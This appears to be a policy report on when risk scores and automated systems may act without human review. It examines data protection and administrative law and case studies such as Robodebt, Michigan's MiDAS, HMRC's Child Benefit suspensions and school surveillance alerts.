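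DWP's model for benefit advances also shows that automated decisions can favour the people they affect. Staff decide on the high-risk requests without seeing the score, which is strong evidence of meaningful involvement. The low-risk requests go through automatically, and the ICO counts approving a benefit as a legal effect, as well as refusing one. If no employee looks at these requests, the automated decisions in this system are probably the payments rather than the refusals, and few people will contest a payment they asked for.

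### What organisations call their own systems

In a 2024 government survey, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of the largest ones, reported making automated decisions. The regulator's draft impact assessment, the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". It infers that true automated decisions are rare because most systems keep some human involvement.

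That inference is generous, because the organisations classified themselves. The legal test depends on what reviewers do, and some systems labelled as decision support would probably fail it. In another survey that the assessment cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, but only 67% reported significant checking. Neither figure measures whether anyone could change the result or ever did.

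### The five designs under each regime

The table shows how the three sets of rules apply to the five designs. The second design is split in two because the law may treat people above and below the cut-off differently. The last column assumes that the use is listed in Annex III and that the model profiles people.

| Design | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A–22D | EU: AI Act, from December 2027 |
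|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Queue that everyone leaves | Unsettled; applies only if the wait has a significant effect | Applies if the wait has a significant effect, as in the draft's hospital example; how long a wait is unsettled | High-risk |
| 2. Cut-off: people whom staff review | Does not apply if the review is real | Does not apply if the review is meaningful | High-risk |
| 2. Cut-off: people whom staff never reach | Unsettled | Unsettled; the draft's broad definitions point towards yes for essential services | High-risk, but no duty to review each person |
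| 3. Score beside every case | Does not apply if staff decide for themselves; how much reliance is too much is unsettled | Does not apply if staff assess each case and can depart from the score | High-risk |
| 4. Default that staff may override | Unsettled; depends on whether staff reconsider the default | Applies to significant decisions if the default takes effect with nobody assessing the case | High-risk |
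| 5. Score triggers the action | Applies if the effect is significant; needs an exception | Applies if the effect is significant; usually lawful with safeguards | High-risk, but no general duty to review each case first |

Whether the third and fourth designs count as automated decisions depends on how staff behave, and the evidence on whether reviewers defer to a score varies between offices. The same software could be lawful decision support in a team that discusses each case for 20 minutes and an automated decision in a team that clicks through 200 an hour. A default carries more risk than a score alone because the system's choice stands if the reviewer does nothing. Requiring staff to get a supervisor's permission to depart from that choice would also weaken the claim that they have authority to change the decision.

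In the fifth design, the significance of the action matters as much as the lack of review. An automatic letter that offers help with an energy bill probably has no legal or similarly significant effect, so neither Article 22 nor the UK articles would apply. An automatic hold on someone's money can be significant. The ICO's draft gives the example of a frozen bank account, which may leave the person unable to pay for other things. A letter that accuses someone of fraud is hard to classify, since it may cause great distress without changing any right. Data protection law's other requirements, including fairness and accuracy, still apply to all these letters.

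### The person nobody looked at

The table's least certain entry, on unread cases, concerns the largest group of people. In the 10,000-case example, the score determines which 9,800 cases go unread in a given week. If leaving them unread is a decision, it is a solely automated one, because no reviewer has considered them.

The SCHUFA judgment supports treating a low rank as a decision when it means that staff never reach the case. The Court read "decision" broadly so that organisations could not escape Article 22 by dividing up a process. A service that leaves low-scoring applications in a queue for ever would achieve much the same result as one that rejects them automatically. The UK draft's wording also fits, since a low rank is an outcome of analysis that influences what staff do. A manager who set the cut-off could not count as the human involved, because they set it before anyone's case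 arose.

One argument against counting a low rank as an automated decision is that staff capacity, not the score, leaves people out. If staff illness moves the cut-off from rank 200 to rank 150, the person at rank 180 misses a review although their score has not changed. This argument is only partly convincing, because capacity determines how many people miss out, but the score determines which people they are. A stronger objection is that many people below the cut-off lose nothing they had a right to. Someone who never applied for an outreach call is in the same position as before, and someone whom a fraud model ranks low is better off.

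The claim is therefore strongest when a person applies for something the law entitles them to and nobody reads the application. It is much weaker when a person might have benefited from an offer they never knew about. A court could also treat a delay of a few days differently from an indefinite one, in which case the maximum waits described earlier would have legal as well as practical value.

Reviewing each of the 9,800 cases for three minutes would remove the doubt, but it would take 490 hours a week, nearly five times the staff time the service has. The courts are also unlikely to settle the question soon, because people near the bottom of a list rarely learn that the list exists. Uber's drivers, by contrast, complained because they noticed that their accounts had stopped working.

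### The duty to inquire

Public authorities must also follow general principles of administrative law, which apply whether or not a decision counts as automated. In English law, an official must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty, after a 1976 House of Lords judgment. Dutch law similarly requires an authority to gather the relevant facts before it decides.

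An official who receives a fraud flag therefore cannot simply adopt it. If the flag rests on a mismatch between two databases, the official might reasonably check whether one is out of date, or ask the claimant. But officials have wide discretion over how much to investigate, and English courts intervene only if the inquiry was unreasonably limited. Officials must also keep an open mind, so a policy of always following the score could be unlawful even if staff formally sign each decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-known example of a government raising debts without proper inquiries.

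Agencies have to investigate the tool as well as the case. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept the relevant data confidential. The force pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it, but the court held that this did not meet the force's duty under equality law. An agency that buys a risk score likewise cannot rely on reviewers to find the score's faults case by case.

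In data protection law, Article 22 treats the lack of human involvement as a reason to protect someone, but in administrative law it can leave them with no decision to rely on. In the 2018 Australian case of Pintarich, a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him settle a tax debt without paying further interest. The tax office later demanded the interest. Most of the judges held that the letter did not record a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so the taxpayer could not hold the office to it.

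### The United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a state to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it ends certain benefits, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Federal agencies follow a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, which classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or significant effect. The memorandum can therefore cover scores that staff act on, much as the SCHUFA judgment does. California's rules are closer to Europe's. From January 2027, businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, will have to notify people and in many cases let them opt out. But these rules bind private companies and not the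 county agencies that use risk scores to screen reports about children or choose whom to call.

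## What happens when systems act without prior review?

Courts, auditors and official inquiries have examined three programmes that demanded money or stopped payments before anyone had properly looked at the person's case: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS system and a 2025 check on Child Benefit in the UK. Each compared two sets of records or applied a fixed rule, and treated a mismatch as a reason to act. None relied on a predictive score, so their mistakes were not errors of prediction, but much of what followed a mismatch could also follow a high score.

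### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients report their earnings fortnightly. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government checked these reports against tax records, which often cover a much longer period. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021) describes the calculation. The software divided the income in the tax record evenly between fortnights, then compared the result with what the person had reported.

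Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job and claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income while on benefit. If the tax record shows only a total of A$13,000 for the year, averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she gets a bill for A$3,250 that she does not owe.

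The first automatic letter notified people of the difference and asked them to confirm or correct their income by a deadline. If they did not reply or sent too little evidence, the system calculated a debt from the averaged figure and sent a second letter demanding payment. People needed old payslips or bank statements to prevent this. According to a passage of the later Royal Commission report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, some had to prove what they had earned five years earlier. The government could take unpaid debts from tax refunds and bank accounts.

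The government demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone, so all these demands were wrong in law. Nobody has established how many of these people owed nothing. In court, the government maintained that some did owe money, including four of the people who brought the case.

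Officials had early warnings. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in late 2014, before the scheme began. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. Murphy points out that the government could have followed these decisions or appealed against them. Instead, each ruling helped one person, and letters kept going out to everyone else. The government conceded a test case, *Amato*, in November 2019, and the next year it began to cancel the debts and refund the money.

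The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of how the process works. It also recommended that independent experts have access to the algorithms, and that agencies stop pursuing debts that people are disputing. It wanted the benefits agency to alert senior officials to tribunal cases that raise important legal questions, which might have ended Robodebt two years sooner. The government has accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. But the commission asked the government only to consider introducing two of the most important measures, a legal framework for automation and a body to audit it.

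A first settlement in 2021 cost the government A$112 million. After the Royal Commission uncovered new documents, the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million in June 2026. This settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death. Beach expects the last individual payments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

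### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with information from employers and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. In some cases it spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt averaged income over fortnights. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have hidden wages.

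According to court records, the system then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which asked whether they had intentionally given false information but did not explain the suspicion. The claimant had ten days to reply. If they missed the deadline or chose certain answers, the system issued a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. The penalty was four times the overpayment, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest. The agency could collect this debt from wages and tax refunds.

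Claimants and their lawyers drew attention to the errors, and a group of them sued in federal court in 2015. The agency had stopped making fully automated fraud findings by September of that year. It later reviewed its past decisions and reported these results in 2017:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share that proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
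| Some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

These shares amount to about 44,000 wrong findings. The often-quoted figure of 93% for MiDAS comes from an earlier review of 22,427 computer-only cases. The second row of the table shows that a process in which people took some part still wrongly accused thousands of claimants. The gap between the rows does not measure how much staff helped, because they may have worked on different kinds of case.

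Michigan refunded about $21 million, and in 2017 it reduced its penalties for unemployment fraud. In 2022, after the state's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages, the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

### The Child Benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. A claimant who moves abroad usually loses the right to it, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. HMRC therefore asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, for travel records. These come mainly from information passengers give before travelling, so they include people who booked a flight but never took it. The Home Office advised HMRC not to use the records alone to decide where someone lived.

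The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a 2024 pilot in which HMRC followed that advice. The Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants and identified those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked payroll records and removed the 12% of matches that showed signs of a job in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people and asked them for evidence that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible, so roughly 1,400 eligible people may have lost payments for a time even with these precautions.

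The full programme began in August 2025 with three changes:

- **Payroll check.** HMRC had to use temporary staff, who were not experienced enough for this check, so it moved the check to the end of the process.
- **Letter.** People who had travelled to most European countries now got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, instead of six pages.
- **Travel data.** The Home Office searched five years of records instead of one. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the programme had started.

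The remaining early checks showed only whether a claimant had died, had stopped receiving the benefit or was already under enquiry. Before the payment stopped, nobody looked for evidence that the person still lived in the UK. People in Northern Ireland were especially at risk of wrongly losing the payment, because someone who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin appeared never to have returned.

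By October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries. Published counts of how many were wrong differ widely. HMRC first wrote that it had confirmed that 3,673 people, or 15%, were eligible, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives over 8,000 eligible claimants. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports about 13,700 wrongful suspensions, 9,600 ineligible claimants and 500 unresolved cases.

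The early figure was low because most enquiries were still open. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of claimants were ineligible and that 59% were either confirmed as eligible or removed because of payroll checks. The count of 8,000 probably leaves out the people removed by payroll checks, although their payments had stopped. The 59% figure is also inexact. HMRC eventually let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so a few may have kept a benefit they should have lost. HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible.

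The Detail, a Northern Irish news site, exposed the problem after families there lost their payments, and calls to HMRC rose during October. Within two to four weeks, HMRC stopped opening enquiries, restored a simpler payroll check, reinstated some payments automatically and apologised. By the end of December, it had completed 93% of the enquiries into people it found eligible, but it could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average for their money. By April 2026, it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

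The most important change, reported in The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, is that families now get a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. When HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026, it restored the payroll check at the start of the process and excluded Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland. It limited the programme to 50 new cases a week at first, then 100.

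### What carries over to risk scores

In all three programmes, the records only approximated the fact that mattered. A flight booking is weak evidence of where someone lives, and yearly income is a poor guide to what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Risk scores have the same weakness when developers train a model on a convenient substitute, such as spending, which the American health score used to represent illness.

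One advantage of a score over a data match is that a service that has tested its model should know how often a high score is wrong. In the 10,000-case example, a manager would know that about 160 of 200 automatic letters were going to the wrong people. A data match comes with no error rate, and officials can easily mistake it for a fact.

Treating silence as confirmation is at least as dangerous when the suspicion comes from a score. Suppose the 200 letters ask people to prove their innocence, and half of the 160 innocent people fail to reply in time. If the service records them as confirmed cases along with the 40 real ones, it will count 120 successes and report a precision of 60%, when the true figure is 20%. A model retrained on these records would partly learn to flag people who do not answer letters.

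Errors from a score may also be harder to expose. Robodebt's averaging was one rule, so a single test case could settle whether it was lawful. The Belfast families shared a route home, which helped journalists see the pattern. People wrongly flagged by a model may have nothing obvious in common, and each may assume that theirs is the only case. Uber's automatic blocking of drivers, which led to the Dutch fine, used fraud signals and customer ratings, so it was closer to a score.

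### When it is better to act first

Prior review takes time, and waiting can do more harm than a mistake. A bank that suspects a thief is using a customer's card cannot sensibly put the case in a queue until Monday. The choice depends on three quantities: *p*, the chance that the suspicion is right; *L*, the loss from waiting if it is right; and *H*, the harm from acting if it is wrong. Acting first does more good than waiting if:

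- *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

If waiting for review would cost £400 when a card has been stolen, and a wrongful block would cause the customer £10 of inconvenience, the bank should block the card whenever the chance of theft is above about 2.4%. At a precision of 5%, 100 automatic blocks would prevent £2,000 of losses and cause £950 of inconvenience. Automatic blocking is then worthwhile even though 19 out of 20 blocks are wrong, as long as customers can unblock the card in a minute.

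Human reviewers can also be inconsistent. Two of them may decide identical cases differently, and one may be stricter at the end of a long day or towards people they distrust. Software treats the same data the same way every time. This is an advantage when the rule is sound, but Robodebt applied the same mistake to hundreds of thousands of people.

Automatic action is easiest to defend when it helps the person. When DWP pays a low-risk benefit advance automatically, for example, a review would only make the claimant wait. If the payment is a mistake, the department bears the loss.

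The same test gives little support to HMRC's immediate suspensions. At 2026–27 rates, a month's Child Benefit is about £117 for one child and £195 for two. About 9,000 of the people in the first rollout were ineligible, so giving everyone a month's notice would have cost about £1.1 million if each ineligible person had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two. The National Audit Office reports estimated savings of £60 million from the same enquiries, so notice would have cost at most about 3% of that. It would have spared most of the eligible families from losing any money.

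### When gambling firms must act automatically

The British Gambling Commission goes further than permitting automatic action, and in some cases requires it. Its Social Responsibility Code provision 3.4.3, which took full effect in 2023, covers online operators. They must monitor customers for signs of harm, using indicators such as how much people spend, how long they play and how their behaviour changes. When an operator finds what its own procedures define as strong indicators of harm, it has to do four things:

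- act promptly through an automated process
- stop marketing to the customer and prevent them from taking up new bonus offers
- have staff manually review how the automated process worked in that customer's case
- give the customer an opportunity to contest any automated decision that affects them

Acting before review can limit losses that would grow while a case waits for staff. A customer who starts losing heavily at midnight may have lost a month's wages by the time an employee opens the file at nine. If the system acts on a false warning, the customer misses a bonus offer or has to wait before making another deposit. Closing an account is more serious, but the operator can usually restore access after a review.

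The manual review covers every affected customer, so it is much stronger than a spot check. But it may come after the action, which would then still lack meaningful human involvement under UK data protection law. The provision also sets no deadline in hours or days for the review, so a firm with too few reviewers could build up a long backlog.

The greater weakness is that each operator decides which indicators count as strong. Operators earn money from customers who lose, so they have a financial reason to set a high threshold. The rule does require them to evaluate whether their approach works and show the Commission the results, but this will reveal that the threshold is too high only if they also examine customers the system did not flag.

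### Automating only what fresh audits support

In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (August 2026), Deng proposes a stricter rule for when software may act alone. The example is a company that scores transactions for fraud. It can automatically approve transactions with low scores, automatically block those with high scores, and have staff review the rest. Under Deng's rule, the company may automate a range of scores only while recent random audits show that errors in that range stay under a limit. In most of the tests, the limits were 2% fraud among automatic approvals and 5% legitimate transactions among automatic blocks.

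The audits have to be random because the company otherwise learns little about the transactions its staff never see. They have to be recent because fraudsters change their methods. Deng proves that past outcomes and current scores can never guarantee today's error rate by themselves. The same records are consistent with a day on which every approved transaction is fraudulent and with a day on which none is. The company therefore has to assume some limit on how fast the error rate can worsen, and it has to choose this number before it looks at the audit results. It can automate a range of scores if:

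- upper estimate of the error rate + (assumed worsening per day × average age of the audits in days) ≤ limit

The upper estimate is set high enough that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed it. It stays above zero even if the audits find no errors, as Lonkar also notes for software that reads financial documents. For a single test at 95% confidence, a company would need 149 audits without an error to show that the rate is below 2%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Deng's method needs more audits because it tests many cut-offs repeatedly.

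One worked record uses a public set of online payments. The company audits 10% of transactions and learns each outcome three days later.

| | |
|---|---|
| Range of scores tested for automatic approval | 0 to 0.0373 |
| Audits in that range | 6,643, with an average age of 15 days |
| Fraud found in those audits | 85 cases (1.28%) |
| Upper estimate of the error rate | 1.906% |
| Assumed worsening | none |
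| Limit | 2%, so the company may automate |
| Transactions that day | 3,267 |
| Approved automatically | 2,777 |
| Left for staff to decide | 490 |
| Audits of automatic approvals | 308 |
| Total reviews by staff | 798 (24.4%) |

Of the 2,777 approved transactions, 41 (1.48%) turned out to be fraudulent, which was within the limit. But the upper estimate of the error rate was only 0.094 percentage points below the limit, and the audits were 15 days old on average. If the company had assumed that the error rate could worsen by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day, it would have had to automate a narrower range or none.

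Audits use the same staff time that automation is meant to save. For the online payments, with the same three-day delay, the share of transactions that staff had to review changed as follows:

| Share of transactions audited | Total share reviewed by staff |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At an audit rate of 5%, the company had too little evidence to automate as much as it could have, so more transactions went to staff. Above 10%, the extra audits took more time than they saved. The best rate depends on the data, and in two other datasets, one of card payments and one of Bitcoin transactions, it was 20% when outcomes were known immediately. Delayed outcomes also reduced automation. At a 20% audit rate, the share of Bitcoin transactions handled automatically fell from 75% with no delay to 42% with a delay of seven periods.

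Automatic blocking was much harder to justify than automatic approval. The audits supported some automatic blocking in only one of the three main datasets, the Bitcoin transactions. High scores are rare, so a company collects evidence about them slowly, and many of the people behind them may be honest.

The assumption about worsening is the weakest part of the method, because no test of current scores can confirm it. In one simulation, the true error rate had risen just above the limit. A company that wrongly assumed no worsening authorised automation in up to 99.96% of runs, compared with at most about 4% for a company that assumed the right amount. Assuming 1.5 times the right amount almost eliminated false authorisations, but it also cut the share of safe ranges that the company could automate from 29.5% to 1.2%.

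Deng simulated the audits on old public data, so nobody yet knows how the framework would work with real staff. The framework also gives every error the same weight, so a £5 fraud counts as much as a £5,000 one. Even if the average error rate is acceptable, the rate for a particular group could be much higher.

Even so, the framework would have flagged the Child Benefit suspensions. In HMRC's pilot, which used a random sample, up to 39% of the people whose payments were suspended were eligible, nearly eight times Deng's 5% limit for wrongful blocks. HMRC took the same result as support for immediate suspension, because its other Child Benefit checks had found only 50% of claimants ineligible. It had not set a limit in advance on how many eligible families it would suspend. It then removed the payroll check and unknowingly searched five years of travel data. Deng's guarantee holds only for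 a fixed model and fixed cut-offs, so after changes like these a company would have to collect new evidence before acting automatically again.

### How the cases compare

| | Can the action be reversed? | Who has to prove what? | Error rate | Speed of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Refunds returned the money, but could not undo the distress or the deaths | Recipients had to disprove an averaged income | No averaging-only debt had a legal basis; the number of people who owed nothing is unknown | More than four years to stop; compensation continues until 2028 |
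| MiDAS | Partly, through refunds and damages | Claimants had ten days to answer a fraud questionnaire | 85% for the computer alone | Nearly two years to stop; review results in 2017 |
| Child Benefit, 2025 | Payments could resume, but families went without them in the meantime | Claimants had to show that they lived in the UK | About 59% | Two to four weeks to change the process; most eligible cases closed by the end of December |
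| Gambling rule | Usually | The operator must review each case, and the customer may contest it | Unknown | Depends on the operator |
| Deng's framework | Not considered | The company must produce evidence before it automates | Under a set limit, if the assumptions hold | The company checks the evidence every period, but outcomes arrive late |

A high error rate alone did not bring a quick correction. MiDAS was wrong more often than the Child Benefit programme but ran about eight times as long. HMRC moved faster because thousands of people lost a regular payment within the same few weeks, and journalists found them. Robodebt's victims also complained, and the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but ministers and senior officials defended it for three more years.

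The burden of proof affected how many errors occurred and how long they took to find. In all three failures, the agency could treat a missing reply as confirmation, so its results looked better when people didn't reply because they had moved house, lost their payslips or stopped checking an online account. Under the gambling rule, staff must look at the case even if the customer doesn't reply.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on how quickly someone reverses it. A bank customer can unblock a card in a minute and lose almost nothing. A family with two children that misses six weeks of Child Benefit is about £270 short, and a refund in December comes too late to pay bills due in October.

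## When should a score not trigger contact on its own?

A service that has flagged a case can contact the person at once, have someone review the case first, or leave the person alone. The best choice depends on how often the flags are right and on what a mistaken contact does to the person. A short calculation can compare the three options.

### What a contact is worth

Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *B* the benefit of contacting someone rightly flagged, and *H* the harm of contacting someone wrongly flagged. The average value of automatic contact, per flag, is:

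- *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

A review costs *c* in staff time. If reviewers pass a share *s* of the right flags and a share *f* of the wrong ones, the average value of reviewing first is:

- *spB* − *f*(1 − *p*)*H* − *c*

Leaving the person alone is worth zero. Any units will do as long as they are the same throughout. Staff who don't know what numbers to use can ask themselves how many needless contacts they would accept to make one useful contact. If they would accept two, *B* is twice *H*.

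Suppose 20% of flags are correct, as in the 10,000-case example. Suppose also that reviewers approve 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones, at a cost of 0.5 per review. The table compares a serious contact, such as a visit about a child's safety, with a harmless reminder.

| Value per flag | Serious contact (*B* = 10, *H* = 5) | Harmless reminder (*B* = 1, *H* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 0 | 0 |
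| Contact at once | −2 | 0.12 |
| Review first | 0.9 | −0.33 |
| "Review" that passes every flag | −2.5 | −0.38 |

For every ten serious contacts made automatically, two people gain 10 points each and eight lose 5 each, a net loss of 20 points. Review turns this into a net gain by stopping most of the needless contacts. For the reminder, a review uses up 0.5 points per flag and can prevent at most 0.08 points of harm, so the software should send the message without review. In the last row, reviewers approve everything, so the results are the same as with automatic contact and the effort of reviewing is wasted.

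With the figures for a serious contact, more than a third of flags must be right for automatic contact to do more good than no contact, and more than about 73% must be right for it to do better than human review.

Suppose a service has 200 flags and time to review 50. On the same figures, reviewing those 50 gains 45 points, but sending letters automatically to the other 150 people loses 300. The service should not contact those 150 people until somebody can review their cases.

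Waiting for a review can also reduce the benefit of a right contact. If *D* is the benefit lost by waiting, reviewing first is worth *sp*(*B* − *D*) − *f*(1 − *p*)*H* − *c*. The next table keeps *H* at 5 and varies the benefit.

| Benefit of a right contact | Contact at once | Review first, no delay | Review first, half the benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
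| 100 | 16 | 17.1 | 8.1 |

In the first row, review becomes worse than doing nothing if delay destroys more than half the benefit. Automatic contact still loses 2 points per flag, so the service should then contact nobody. Delay favours automatic contact only when the benefit is large enough for automatic contact to beat doing nothing, which here means above 20. At a benefit of 30, automatic contact is better than review if delay destroys more than about 46% of the benefit. At 100, a loss of about 6% is enough. An emergency can therefore justify contact without review, but the service has to show that the benefit is large and disappears quickly.

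Few services know *B* or *H*, and the calculation leaves out harm to people who are never flagged but change their behaviour because they know a system is watching. Some warning signs are easier to recognise than to price. A score should not trigger contact without a review if any of these is true:

- most flags are wrong, and a wrong contact costs the person more than a moment's annoyance
- the message reveals a sensitive inference, for example about someone's mental health
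- the person must respond or lose something
- the contact brings police or another body that can detain people
- nobody has checked the person's identity or current situation
- the service has no help to offer
- the developers tested the score for a different use

### Alerts about schoolchildren

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm or violence. The companies don't publish rates of false alerts, so the only figures come from districts that keep their own. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework.

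At that rate, about 35% of the alerts were worth someone's attention. With the figures for a serious contact, that precision makes automatic contact worth about 0.25 points per flag and review worth 2.3. Lawrence sends its alerts to school staff, which is the better design, but the software also deleted photographs from the accounts of students in a photography class without waiting for staff, because it had flagged them for nudity. The principal's office called the students in, and those who had copies could show that the alarm was false, but the others no longer had the evidence.

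The district argues that the alternative was worse. Its older content filter, which only matched keywords, produced 546,572 detections for review after Gaggle's launch, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use*. That is a good reason to replace the filter, but it doesn't settle what should happen after an alert.

A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, makes a stronger case for tolerating false alarms. She says in Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* that an alert lets her meet a student she might not otherwise have met. If a wrong flag leads only to a friendly chat, *H* is small and low precision matters much less. But in one year Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students there, about a tenth of the district's enrolment, including a quarter of the students at its arts school. One girl had to see the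 principal over a short story. In Lawrence, the software flagged a student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Students who hear of such cases may stop writing about their troubles on any device an adult can read, and the district's count of false alarms would not include the pleas for help it misses as a result.

An alert can do far more harm when it reaches the police. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with classmates who had been teasing her about her tan. Gaggle's software flagged the joke, and police arrested her the same morning. She spent the night in a cell. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and did not let her talk to her parents until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had misused a tool meant to catch problems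 before they reach law enforcement.

Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to police immediately. Under a rule like that, an employee who reads a message and recognises it as a bad joke may still feel obliged to report it. The school then gains little from the employee's judgement, because *f* is close to 1.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary mental health examinations of children under a state law for people who may endanger themselves or others. That is about one examination for every seven alerts. Some may have saved lives, but a lawyer who works on the issue told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic, and no published figures show how many of the 72 examinations were needed.

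Schools have little time when someone may be about to shoot, but a person can review an alert very quickly. ZeroEyes, a company that searches security-camera footage for guns, has an employee look at each picture its software selects and alert the police only if the gun is real, according to the public radio station KCUR (2025). Looking at one picture should take seconds. A typed sentence takes longer to judge, but a trained person on call could still read the surrounding conversation in a few minutes. A school that cannot arrange this should at least send the alert to a parent or counsellor before an officer.

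Evidence on the benefits is much thinner. Lawrence officials say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The company claims to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, but the digital rights group EFF points out that Gaggle designed the measure itself. When someone in Kansas asked Gaggle about its system in 2024, the company said intellectual property concerns prevented it from answering fully, according to MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*. A school cannot estimate *p* or *B* from a marketing claim, and it would do better to keep its own record of what each alert turned out to be.

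### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned Twitter for signs of distress. It emailed users whenever someone they followed posted words or phrases on its list. The email linked to the tweet and to advice on offering support. Samaritans said the app was meant to give people a second chance to see a worrying message from a friend.

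The person who wrote the tweet got no notice and had not consented. An employer, a former partner or a bully who followed them could sign up. People with mental health problems objected that the app would make them censor themselves or leave a place where they had found support. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days, apologised, and closed it permanently the following March.

The charity argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. The UK's data protection regulator disagreed in a December 2014 letter, which Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces. The regulator wrote that the app's search for keywords "triggered an automated decision about an individual", and that an email from a respected charity carries weight that the original tweet does not. It concluded that the app risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law. EDRi similarly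 said at the time that the app's guess about someone's state of mind was arguably new personal data, and that its accuracy was far from certain.

The regulator also cited media reports that only 4% of the alerts were genuine. Nobody seems to have checked that figure properly, but if it is right, 24 false alerts were emailed for every genuine one. Sending them all would be worthwhile only if a genuine alert did more than 24 times as much good as a false one did harm.

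A life is worth far more than 24 awkward emails, which is a serious argument for the app. But most genuine alerts would not have saved a life. They would have told a friend something the friend had already read, or prompted a message that changed little. The emails were also not the app's only drawback, since some people stopped posting. However, the regulator knew of no complaint that the app had caused damage, so the evidence mostly shows a risk of harm rather than actual harm.

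Human review would have removed many of the false alerts, but a correct alert could still have reached the wrong person. A service that infers something about someone's mental health has to decide who may learn of it, as well as whether it is true. An offer of help shown privately to the person who wrote the tweet would have disclosed nothing to anyone else.

### Pasco County's visits

From 2015, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of people it thought likely to commit crimes and sent deputies to their homes. *Targeted*, a 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation, reports that every three months a computer scored people on their criminal records. It added points for arrests, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. Appearing in five or more police reports also raised the score, even for a witness or a victim. Analysts then reviewed the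 results by hand and chose 100 names.

Analysts therefore chose everyone on the list, so the contact was not strictly automated. The problem was that nobody had to decide before each visit whether it would do any good. A former lieutenant, who was suing the office, said that managers wanted to know at the end of every shift how many checks each squad had made. Deputies made more than 12,500 checks in about five years, an average of about 13 for each of the 946 people on the list over that time. At least a tenth of those people were under 18.

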